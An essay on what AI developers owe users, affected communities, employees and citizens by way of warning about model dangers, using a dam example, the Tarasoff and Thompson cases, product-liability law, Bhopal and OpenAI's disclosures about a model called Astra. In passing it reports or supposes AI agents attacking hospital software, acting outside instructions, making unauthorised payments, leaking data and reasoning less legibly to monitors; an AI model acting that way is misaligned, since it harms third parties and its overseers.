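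On this ground the claimants are the patients, but the most useful recipients may be the companies that can repair the software. The developer would tell those companies for the patients' sake. A software company may also have a claim of its own, for instance because an attack would damage its business, but the argument does not depend on that. (Whom to tell when warning the endangered would get in the way of a repair is a separate question.)

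Hospitals that run the software have identifiable patients, who may have a claim to disclosure even though nobody can say in advance which of them an attack would injure. Hansson mentions an argument against such claims, which is that trapped miners may have a right to help, but the "statistical" victims of a general hazard are not identifiable, so nobody seems to hold the right. His own example suggests that everyone exposed to the hazard could hold it. A chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%, causing about five extra cases. Doctors cannot tell which five cases the chemical caused, but they can identify the 1,000 people who were exposed, all of whom would have found a warning useful.

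This ground applies to dangers the developer already knows about, and passing on a warning usually takes much less effort than looking for new dangers. A developer might also object that it would have to protect everyone, since a capable enough model could search the world's software for flaws indefinitely, but the argument doesn't require that search. At the start of the hospital case, the developer is like a sole bystander. If a safety institute also learns of the flaws, neither is excused merely because the other could help.

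### Users' reliance

Users have a more specific complaint, because the developer asked them to trust its product.

1. The developer invites users to rely on its model for certain purposes.
2. Users reasonably arrange their affairs on the assumption that it is fit for those purposes.
3. It wrongs people to invite their reliance while hiding a known fact that would change it.
4. So the developer owes users the facts it knows that bear on their reliance.

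The relationship resembles that between a professional and a client. *Professional Responsibilities*, another post on the same blog, describes such relationships as combining special knowledge on one side with special dependence on the other. Here the dependence comes from the invitation to rely, since ignorance alone does not create it.

Users, including businesses that build products on the model, have a claim only to the findings that affect their reliance on it. The finding that the model sometimes acts outside its instructions matters to almost anyone who gives it work. But an accountant has little use for the finding that it can exploit flaws in hospital software, which matters to a hospital that uses the model.

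Developers can answer that users accept terms of service warning that the model makes mistakes, and that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. This is a good answer only if the warning is specific. Watson says that a company violates your right to understand a contract if it uses complex jargon to confuse you. A plainly worded disclaimer need not be confusing, but a user who reads only that the model "may make mistakes" does not learn that the developer has seen it disobey instructions. She cannot waive her claim to a warning about something she has no reason to suspect. Clear notice of what the developer found, given before she commits herself, would meet that claim.

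Some philosophers would deny that customers have a special claim to disclosure. Goodin (1985) argues in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that special responsibilities arise from the vulnerability of the person who benefits, whether or not anyone made a commitment to them. He points out that many more people are vulnerable to us than we have made commitments to. On his view, a patient who never signed up for anything could have as strong a claim as a subscriber. That is a reason to take the patient's claim seriously on other grounds, but the developer still invited the subscriber and not the patient.

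### Citizens' self-government

Voters may need to know about AI risks even if no particular risk is likely to hurt them.

1. Citizens are entitled to decide together, through their votes and representatives, how to govern serious dangers to the public.
2. They cannot decide sensibly without knowing roughly what the dangers are.
3. Developers have knowledge about the dangers that citizens cannot get elsewhere.
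4. So developers owe citizens the knowledge that they need for these decisions.

Watson makes a similar argument about the press. If a journalist misleads readers about a member of parliament who is stealing tax money, they may re-elect him. She holds that the mainstream media's role in a democracy obliges them to inform citizens accurately.

The argument is weakest here, because an AI company has no such role. Raz's right to political participation likewise requires a *government* to publish its plans. A citizen can ask a ministry what it knows and ask her representatives to find out more, but it is less clear what she can demand from a private company.

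Still, private parties can wrong voters, as a company would if it burned ballot papers. Keeping quiet about test results is much less serious, but it comes closer to that kind of wrong if officials depend on the company for the facts, or if the company argues publicly about how the state should regulate it, because voters then hear its conclusions without the evidence. In those circumstances citizens plausibly have a claim against the company as well as against their government. The claim covers what they need to judge policy, such as how dangerous the models are and how often safeguards fail. It would rarely extend to a particular flaw in a particular hospital's software.

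### Employees' participation

Employees help to make the model, so they have a reason to want information that outsiders lack.

1. Employees' work contributes to a danger to other people.
2. People are entitled to know when their work may contribute to serious harm, so that they can decide whether to continue.
3. Many employees cannot know this unless the company tells them.
4. So the company owes those employees information about the danger.

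Watson says you have a right to know about the conditions of your employment, among other things. Horn's review in 3:16 AM mentions American "right to know" laws on toxic chemicals in workplaces, which labour groups won in the 1970s. Those laws protect workers as possible victims. The participation argument also covers an engineer who is safe at her desk but whose work may endanger patients. Her claim is stronger than a canteen cook's, because the cook contributes much less to the model.

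A company has reasons to restrict dangerous findings to a few people, because each extra person could leak them and employees accept confidentiality when they take the job. But employees who agree that their employer may keep some secrets have not agreed to contribute to an unspecified danger. The company can tell an engineer that the model can attack hospitals without revealing the method of attack. For staff whose work is only distantly connected to the model, the risk of leaks may well outweigh the reason to tell them.

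Users can also take part in a danger, as when a customer starts an agent that then breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The same reasoning therefore gives users a claim to disclosure, but a weaker one, because they did not build the agent.

### The company's own promises

A company can also create a duty by promising to disclose something, even if no other ground would have required it.

1. The company publicly promised to disclose certain information.
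2. A promise gives the person who receives it a claim that the promiser keep it.
3. So the company owes the information to the people it promised.

In the case of the suspected affair, Watson holds that the woman may demand the truth if her friend promised to tell her. But it is often unclear to whom a company has made a promise. If a developer gives a government a written commitment to publish its test results, the government is the promisee and could release the developer from the promise. The public could not, just as Y's mother could not release X. A policy on a company's website may not be addressed to anyone in particular.

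Goodin's theory suggests that people can have a claim under such a policy even if it is not a promise, but only a statement of what the company intends to do, which it may have reserved the right to change. According to *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, he applies his principle to promises and contracts too, although people normally think of these as duties that we take on voluntarily. If dependence is what matters, the claimants are those who came to depend on the policy, such as an engineer who took a job because the company said it would publish its safety tests, or a customer who chose its model for the same reason. They would have a complaint even if the policy named neither of them, but someone who never read it would not. The company could reasonably change its policy for future models after giving notice, but it would be harder to justify dropping the policy just after finding something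 unwelcome.

### Comparing the claimants

The hardest cases are people in other countries and people in the future. Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* that the vulnerability principle widens our international and intergenerational responsibilities. The principle therefore supports claims by people who never dealt with the developer. In an essay on duties to fellow countrymen, Goodin also notes that morality seems to demand impartial respect for everyone, yet nearly everybody accepts special duties to some people. Among the grounds for disclosure, self-government depends on membership of a particular political community, but exposure to a risk doesn't depend on any special relationship.

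One could try to avoid the problem by treating the right to know as a human right. The philosopher Mathias Risse argues that such rights are a new generation of human rights. *Epistemic rights as human rights in the age of artificial intelligence* finds his account compelling but questions its universalism, and uses Confucian ideas of knowledge to show what other traditions might add. Foreign publics' claim to disclosure doesn't depend on resolving that dispute, because a patient abroad can appeal to the danger she faces.

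It is unclear whether future people can have a claim at all, since they do not yet exist. Watson thinks that newborn babies have rights to know, which parents or other carers exercise for them. Horn finds her defence of this view strained. Even if Watson is right about babies, they already exist and usually have someone to ask questions for them, while people not yet born have no such carers.

In the table, "affected communities" are people the model may harm even though they don't use it, such as the hospital patients. Each column considers people in one capacity, so a foreign patient counts as part of both an affected community and a foreign public. A claim is weaker if it is more easily overridden or holds only under the condition stated.

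| Ground | Users | Affected communities | Employees | Citizens | Foreign publics | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing a risk | Claim | Claim | Claim, if they work with the model | Weaker: most face only a small share of the risk, unless it is catastrophic | Weaker: as for citizens, since borders do not change exposure | Weaker: damage may last, but they may be unable to hold claims yet |
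| Unequal knowledge, with something at stake | Claim | Claim | Weaker: some already know | Weaker: most have less at stake | Weaker: most have less at stake, though they may have fewer ways to find out | Weaker: much may be at stake, but no warning can reach them yet |
| Ability to prevent harm | Weaker: only if the harm threatens them | Claim | Weaker: only if the harm threatens them | Weaker: only if the harm threatens the public at large | Weaker: as for citizens | Weaker: only if the harm would last, and if they can hold claims |
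| Reliance | Claim | Weaker: they may rely on a hospital that relies on the model | None | None | None | None |
| Self-government | None | None | None | Claim, to what they need to judge policy | Weaker: they can govern the model's use at home, but not its developer | None: they cannot take part in today's decisions |
| Participation | Weaker: they put the model to work but did not build it | None | Claim, stronger for those who contribute more | None | None | None |
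| Promises | Claim, if the company addressed them or they relied on its word | Weaker: few will have known of the promise | Claim, on the same condition as users | Weaker: a promise to "the public" may include them, but few relied on it | Weaker: it may be unclear whether "the public" includes them | None: they can neither accept a promise nor rely on it yet |

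## Should a warning go to those who can act or to those who may be harmed?

In the hospital-software case, an attack threatens the patients, but only the software makers can repair the flaws. A developer could follow the *capacity criterion* and warn whoever can reduce the danger, or follow the *exposure criterion* and warn whoever is in danger.

The argument for warning those who can act is that a warning protects people only if somebody acts on it. Arnold and Llerena write that the information in AI incident reports is "only as valuable as the actions it informs". A report sent to a state agency with little authority takes as much work to produce as one sent to officials who can respond to it. A patient who hears about security flaws in a medical device cannot repair them, and a warning that reaches every patient also reaches attackers.

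The argument for warning the people who may be harmed is that they have the strongest reason to take the warning seriously. Someone else who is able to act may be busy or sceptical, or may work for someone who doesn't want to pay for repairs. People in danger also know things that an expert doesn't, such as which of their neighbours needs help to get downstairs. And since most of the grounds for disclosure imply that it is owed to the people in danger, a company that tells only an expert has to explain how this fulfils its duty to them.

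Often the same person meets both criteria. A tenant whose boiler leaks carbon monoxide is in danger and can switch the boiler off.

### The dam

Suppose a dam above a town of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would kill everyone still in the town. If the owner tells nobody, the expected number of deaths is 100. An engineer who knew about the weakness would prevent 70% of failures. If the residents knew, 95% of them would get out in time.

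| Who hears | Chance of failure | Deaths if the dam fails | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Engineer only | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Residents only | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Both | 3% | 50 | 1.5 |

If the engineer prevents a share *r* of failures and a share *e* of the residents escape, expected deaths are 100 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*). Because *r* and *e* affect the result equally, an owner who could warn only one party, and cared only about deaths, should warn the engineer if *r* is higher and the residents if *e* is higher.

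The residents may be harmed, but they can also act. They can reduce expected deaths by 95, compared with 70 for the engineer, so the capacity criterion also favours warning the residents. Using only the exposure criterion would exclude the engineer, who lives elsewhere, and would result in 3.5 more expected deaths.

The owner should clearly warn both the engineer and the residents, unless one warning undermines the other. Residents who hear that an engineer is already at work might decide to stay at home. If that reduced the share who escaped to below five in six, telling both would lead to more expected deaths than telling the residents alone. The owner should mention the engineer without suggesting that the town is now safe.

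### Do people panic?

The figure of 95% depends on frightened people behaving sensibly, which those in charge often doubt. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, recounts how the utility at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant tried to limit panic by not telling the public, or even government officials, how serious its accident was. After the radiation leak at Fukushima in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, saying they could provoke panic. The delay put residents in more danger, and the government apologised that May. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, cite the case as an example of "elite panic", in which people in authority fear the crowd's reaction more than the disaster. On a smaller scale, *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in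 the Public in Emergencies* notes that stewards at public events use code words to tell each other about a fire.

Disaster research gives this fear little support. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had turned up very few marginal instances of anything like panic. A fire at a Kentucky supper club in 1977 killed 165 people, and Clarke reports that the customers at first queued calmly for the exits. He thinks more would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner. He admits that there are no proper statistics, because nobody has surveyed all disasters, and that uncontrolled flight sometimes happens.

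Survivors' accounts are consistent with this. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* studied 125 survivors of disasters in several European countries. Fear was among the emotions they reported most often, but the actions they reported most often were supporting others and trying to save lives. They gave these accounts an average of four years after the event, and may have remembered themselves as braver than they were.

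There is less evidence on how the belief that people panic affects officials' decisions. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues found 21 relevant sources, 13 of them theoretical. Only one directly tested whether people who believe such myths prefer different ways of handling an emergency.

A more serious problem for the dam's owner may be that people respond too slowly. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent out a ballistic missile alert and took 38 minutes to correct it. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked people what they had done. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and email, so the survey can't establish what share of all Hawaiians did the same.

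Looking for confirmation is reasonable if there is time, but in the dam example it could be fatal. If looking for confirmation cut the share of residents who escape from 95% to 50%, telling only the residents would result in 50 expected deaths, more than the 30 from telling only the engineer. Telling both would result in 15. DeYoung recommends sending a warning through several channels, because people want more than one sign that it is real.

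### Tarasoff and the campus police

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away in Brazil. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, told the campus police and asked them to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered an end to efforts to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October, shortly after she came home.

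Her parents made these allegations in the lawsuit that led to the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Moore had followed the capacity criterion by notifying the police, who could detain a dangerous man when his intended victim could not. The court held that this might not be enough. Once a therapist determines, or should have determined under professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to warn the victim, notifying the police, or taking some other step.

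The court allowed the parents to amend their complaint to argue that the therapists had broken their duty, but it did not find that they had. The parents could argue that reasonable care now required a warning, because the therapists knew that the attempt to confine Poddar had failed and that he was free and still dangerous. The court did not require therapists to warn the victim in every case.

Moore's report gave the police the information, but they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. The duty to her remained with the therapists. Justice Mosk agreed that the case could go ahead but doubted that the law should require therapists to do more than notify the police.

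The therapists' side also argued that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court accepted that prediction is difficult but called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also told therapists to break a patient's confidence only when necessary, and to do so discreetly. A developer that is unsure what its test results mean faces a similar difficulty, but its warning might have to reach far more people.

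### A threat to nobody in particular

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court, the Supreme Court of California, refused to extend the duty to a vaguer threat. A county had released a juvenile offender, James F., on temporary leave to his mother's home. He had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county didn't tell his mother, the police or local parents. Within a day of his release, he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

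The court held that the county had no duty to warn any of them, because James had not threatened an identifiable victim. It feared that if authorities had to announce every such release, the warnings would be too numerous to have much effect, and it reasoned that parents already told their children to beware of strangers. It saw little use in telling the police, who would have no duty to act, or the mother, who would probably not tell her neighbours.

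Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought the county owed a duty of care to every foreseeable victim, and that its ability to identify the victim affected only *how* it should protect him. Even if the county couldn't sensibly warn every family, he argued, it could have warned James's mother, who might have kept him away from small children. Tobriner compared her to a patient whose medication makes driving dangerous. The doctor must warn the patient to protect other people on the road, even though nobody can identify them in advance.

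Tobriner's position is morally more persuasive. On his view, the people exposed to a risk are owed the warning, but when they are too many or too hard to find to warn directly, it should go to someone who can act on it. The majority reasoned as though a duty to people the county could not usefully warn would require nothing of it.

Neither case settles what an AI developer owes to the public. Both concerned danger from another person's conduct, where California law traditionally imposed a duty only if there was a special relationship. A developer whose model is misused by a criminal is more like the therapist, while one whose model attacks a hospital during the developer's own tests is more like someone who endangers others directly. The Thompson majority also accepted that a releasing agency might be liable for failing to warn an identifiable group that it could effectively warn. The town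 below the dam is such a group, and the patients of hospitals that run the vulnerable software may be one too. But the risk that some future model will contribute to a disaster falls on nearly everyone, and the court's worry about too many warnings applies there, because people who got a notice with every new model might soon stop reading them.

### Residents who cannot leave

Suppose a landslide has blocked the only road out of the town. Telling only the residents now leaves 100 expected deaths, while telling the engineer leaves 30, whether or not the residents are also told. If the owner still owes the residents a warning, the reason cannot be that they would use it to escape.

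Residents could at least settle their affairs. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a review of research on advanced cancer, quotes a patient who says that with some idea of the time left, "you can put your life in order". Even a few minutes can matter. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* collected tweets from the Hawaii alert, including one in which a frightened person wrote "I love you all". But the cancer patients knew they were seriously ill. Residents with a 3% chance of dying might not bother to write a will, and some would have nobody outside the town to leave anything to. This argument also gives the owner little reason to warn a resident whose affairs are in order, yet it would be strange if she had a weaker claim to the truth than a neighbour who still had to settle his.

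The owner might instead owe the warning because the residents' lives count in decisions about the dam. The owner keeps the reservoir full for its own benefit and exposes them to the danger, so the argument from imposing a risk applies to them whether or not they can leave. If the dam held and the residents discovered years later that the owner had known of the danger, even those who would have done nothing differently could complain that the owner had decided what risk they would live with, without telling them. A passing hiker who noticed the crack and told only the engineer would be much less open to that complaint, because the hiker didn't put them at risk.

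If the owner waited and explained itself afterwards, that would go some way towards treating the residents properly if the dam held, but a failure would kill the people with the strongest complaint before they could hear the explanation.

### The objection from distress

One objection to warning trapped people is that it only frightens them. With the engineer at work, the dam holds 97 times in 100, so their fear would nearly always turn out to be unnecessary.

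People can behave well in a disaster and still be very afraid. Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) analysed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii. Anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes during the false alert, and for some people it remained high for at least two days.

Fear may be harder to bear when people can do nothing about its cause. *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake* notes that studies found psychological harm after people learned their genetic risk of Huntington's disease, which is uncontrollable, but no serious rise in distress after they learned their risk of more manageable conditions such as heart disease. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* found that among 3,414 people without cognitive impairment who learned their risk of Alzheimer's disease, those at higher risk had more intrusive thoughts.

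Other medical evidence is less worrying. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* cites a review that found little effect on depression, anxiety or stress, although the studies excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression. Learning the result did worsen performance on memory tests. It was also useful for planning, as carriers of the risk gene were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance. In *Psychosocial impact of prognostic genetic testing in uveal melanoma patients*, patients with a form of eye cancer showed no significant change in general distress after a poor prognosis, and their depressive symptoms fell.

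Not knowing can be distressing too. One carer in *Outcomes of prognostication in people living with advanced cancer* called it "just awful", though a patient in the same study described being more than depressed for a while. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* surveyed 500 people after the nerve-agent poisoning in the English city. About 41% had moderate or high anxiety, including 7% with high anxiety. People who could not rule out that they had been exposed were more likely to be anxious. The respondents already knew about the poisoning, however, while the residents below the dam suspect nothing, so secrecy would spare them the fear for as long as the secret lasted.

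Distress is therefore a real drawback of warning people who can do nothing, but it is a weak reason for the owner to decide for them that they should never know. A doctor can usually ask patients whether they want a test result, but the owner cannot ask the residents whether they want to hear about a danger without revealing that there is one. The owner also benefits from their silence, so it is badly placed to judge how much bad news they can bear. The objection is strongest when the danger is slight and brief. If the engineer can make the dam safe by evening, the owner could reasonably tell the residents the next morning.

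### What people can do once they know

The residents could also protest. Telling them saves nobody if everyone else behaves as before, but a thousand frightened people may be able to pressure the owner to lower the reservoir, hire a second engineer or clear the road. If this raised the share of failures prevented from 70% to 80%, expected deaths would fall from 30 to 20.

This changes how the capacity criterion should apply. The residents cannot organise against a danger they haven't heard of, so if the owner finds no one in the town able to act, that may be only because it hasn't warned them. Exposed people become able to act politically when they learn of the danger, and the owner should count that ability before it concludes that a warning would be useless.

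The Thompson majority treated a similar effect as a drawback. It feared that a duty to warn the neighbours would make the authorities less willing to release offenders, partly because the warnings would take up so much staff time. California's legislature had chosen to run release programmes, which gave the court a reason to protect them. A developer that chooses its own release date has no such legislative decision to rely on.

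A developer also cannot tell in advance who will be able to help. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face breach, useful questions came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, most of them outside government. They expect the investigation to go much better because these people discussed the breach in public. Emergency planners likewise make a mistake when they ignore what the public will do. In their review, Alkalai Tavori and colleagues say that ordinary people often take casualties to the nearest hospital themselves, and that hospitals need to prepare for this. They also warn that uncoordinated volunteers can become a burden, for instance when several teams search the same rubble.

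Protest takes time, so it offers little to people whose dam will fail tonight. It is also easier for the residents, who share one large danger and can meet in the town hall, than for hospital patients, who are scattered, may each face only a small risk, and many of whom will be too ill to campaign. A patients' association could still press hospitals to keep paper records ready in case their computers fail, but it would need to know about the danger, even if the developer told it only after the repair.

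## What are users and affected communities owed?

Of all the people an AI developer might have to warn, users are the most like ordinary customers, whom companies have long had to warn about dangerous products. In the United States, courts work out this duty state by state. Many draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose 1998 volume on product liability summarises the rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, so courts can reject its version. Whether software such as an AI model counts as a product is also contested.

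### Warnings about products

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) explains that liability for a missing warning depends on what was reasonable, whereas a company is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Companies don't have to warn buyers of obvious dangers, such as that a knife cuts, but a hidden danger can require a warning even if no one can remove it, because a buyer who knows about it can decide not to use the product.

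Companies cannot defend a poor warning just by showing that their rivals' warnings are no better. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found that the owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost.

Section 10 covers warnings after the sale. A seller is liable for harm if a reasonable company in its position would have given a later warning, which depends on four conditions:

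- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack. The car's only notice about riding on the back was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. In 2003, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the maker, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal district judge in New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would accept section 10 and allowed evidence that Textron should have warned people after the sale. He did not decide that Textron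 was liable.

Textron had sold the car to a dealer, not to Jenks, and the dealer leased it to the racetrack. Textron could have warned the dealer for the sake of people like Jenks. The dealer would then have been the recipient of the warning and Jenks the claimant.

An AI developer can meet the second and third conditions more easily than Textron could, at least for its users. Users have accounts, and the developer can warn them on the screen they already use. It also keeps supplying the model, so it can hardly say that its part ended with the sale. Patients in the hospital-software case have no accounts with the developer, and few could do anything technical about the flaw.

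The law protects bystanders to some extent. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* summarises the Restatement's basic rule, which makes sellers liable for harm to "persons or property" and does not mention whether the injured person was a customer. But this rule provides compensation after an injury rather than a warning before it. The Institute's commentary on section 2(c) extends warnings to people other than buyers and users if they can reduce or avoid the danger, which is close to the capacity criterion. A developer might therefore have to warn a hospital's computer staff but not its patients, much as a drug maker can usually warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient.

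An injured patient might also struggle to show that a warning would have helped. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* criticises a draft of the Restatement for requiring this proof, arguing that this gives sellers too little incentive to warn about dangers they cannot remove. At the time, most courts presumed that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

### What users cannot agree to

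Suppose a developer gives its users an excellent warning, and they all read it and accept the risk. Each user then has much less ground for complaint if the model harms her, but her acceptance doesn't weaken anyone else's complaint, because she has no authority to waive it.

When a risk is small, such as an agent that might delete its user's files, the user bears nearly all the danger and can choose whether to accept it. A catastrophe would also harm people who don't use the model. Suppose 800 million of the world's 8 billion people use a model, and a disaster it caused would be equally likely to kill anyone. Nine-tenths of the expected deaths would be among non-users, who never agreed to the risk.

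Even users have agreed to less than it seems. A user's acceptance covers what the model may do to her when she uses it, but it is hard to read that acceptance as covering what strangers may do to her with the same model. She can avoid a fire by refusing to buy a faulty toaster, but if she cancels her subscription to a model that can be used to attack hospitals, she remains almost exactly as exposed, because about 800 million other people still have it.

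We let motorists endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, but public authorities, not the motorists themselves, set the speed limits and license the drivers. A government can do things here that a subscriber to an AI service cannot, but whether it can accept a risk from AI on its citizens' behalf is a separate question.

A business customer can also accept risks only for itself. A hospital that buys access to a model can accept the chance of losing money, but it cannot waive its patients' right to complain if the model injures them.

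So a developer cannot use its terms of service to justify telling only its users. Users still need to hear about dangers to other people because, like the patient on medication in Justice Tobriner's dissent, they can reduce those dangers. For example, a user who knows that an agent sometimes attacks outside systems can refuse to give it internet access.

### What OpenAI told people about Astra

OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of how much a user can learn about a model's risks. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of its cybersecurity scale. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with "the safety and security communities". Axios'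 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Axios the news first.

That was much faster than was usual in early 2025. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued then that companies should tell the public about a capability closer to when they notice it, to give people longer to prepare, and OpenAI did so with Astra's hacking skills.

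An ordinary reader would have found the August notice hard to follow. It defined Critical partly by the ability to develop "functional zero-day exploits", which are working attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) traced the rating to OpenAI's 29-page Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and described the company's new safeguards, again mostly in technical language.

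On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and explained it more plainly. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The notice's section "What this will mean for users" explained that safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but it listed no hazards.

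Press accounts were simpler. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) gave "hacking concerns" as the reason for the limits in its Fortune headline. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card and a seven-point summary. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by calling Astra the world's most intelligent and most aligned model, then gave its benchmark scores.

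### Could an ordinary user use it?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains facts that ordinary users need, but with the appendices added later in September, it has about 250,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks designed to provoke mistakes. Under the default setting, which tells the agent when to ask for approval, the rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 4.5% for data leaks, compared with 7.4% and 8.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were unusually difficult, so these figures do not predict how often Astra goes wrong in normal use, but they would give a bookkeeper good reason to check its payments.

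The bookkeeper would not find the figures in OpenAI's seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI says there that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to do such things, but not how often Astra still failed. Astra does worse than Sol on only one point, which is that OpenAI can learn less about its misbehaviour from its written reasoning. To understand that point, a reader has to get through terms such as "steganographic CoT reasoning".

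Late in the full card, OpenAI warns that its monitoring system may miss misaligned behaviour, and that harmful actions can occur before the system intervenes. This is perhaps the most useful sentence in the card for users. It is easy to understand, but few people who just want help with their email will read that far.

These documents therefore inform specialists much better than ordinary users. Like the notice on Textron's dashboard, which was accurate, they are in the wrong place for users. A developer could instead show the relevant finding when a user is about to give an agent access to her bank account.

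There is a limit to how many such notices would help. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that a warning costs almost nothing to add, so omitting one can easily look negligent after an accident, but that too many may desensitise or confuse people. Users may not need to read system cards to learn of a dramatic finding such as the Critical rating, because journalists and security experts read the cards on their behalf. But they are less likely to hear about the rate at which an agent leaks an accountant's files, which is unlikely to make the news. A short notice about the few findings that should change what users do would avoid most of the clutter.

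Corrections raise the same problem after release. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test, and it recorded the change at the top of the card. Such a note reaches only people who return to the card, and someone who had chosen Astra for medical questions because of the first scores would have had little reason to reread it.

### Bhopal and the right to know

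People who live near a dangerous factory, unlike its customers, may get nothing from it except the risk. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through crowded neighbourhoods. It killed thousands of people, though estimates of the total still vary widely. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. Most residents had not known what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked, and local doctors did not know how to treat the victims.

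Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard for Americans to see Bhopal as a foreign problem. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986.

| What a company must report | Who receives the report | When |
|---|---|---|
| That it holds an extremely hazardous substance above a set amount | State commission and local planning committee | Within 60 days |
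| An accidental release above a set amount | State commission and local planning committee | Immediately, with a written account to follow |
| The hazardous chemicals it stores | State commission, local planning committee and fire department | Yearly |
| Its releases of listed toxic chemicals | The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state | Yearly |

The local committees include firefighters, hospital staff, journalists and community groups as well as companies. They write a plan for chemical emergencies, including evacuation. Residents can read the plan and ask what a plant stores, and the EPA publishes figures on toxic releases. A company can withhold the exact identity of a chemical as a trade secret, although a doctor treating a patient can obtain it. Under a related law, people can see some accident scenarios only in reading rooms.

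The Act meets both criteria from the dam example because it informs the fire brigade, which can act, and the neighbours, who are exposed. It also gives ordinary people something close to a claim, because any person can sue a company that fails to file certain reports.

That right is weaker than it looks, because people can sue over a report that is still missing but may get nothing for one that came too late to use. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the US Supreme Court dismissed an environmental group's suit against a Chicago manufacturer that had filed its reports years late, after the group warned that it would sue. The Court reasoned that none of the remedies the group sought would make up for any harm the delay had done to it.

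### Did publishing the figures reduce pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory consists of yearly figures on toxic releases. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Supporters often credit the publicity for the decline.

Some evidence supports this. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) compared polluting companies' stock returns on the day the EPA first released the data, in June 1989, with the returns that movements in the wider market would predict. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, so investors learned something new from the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

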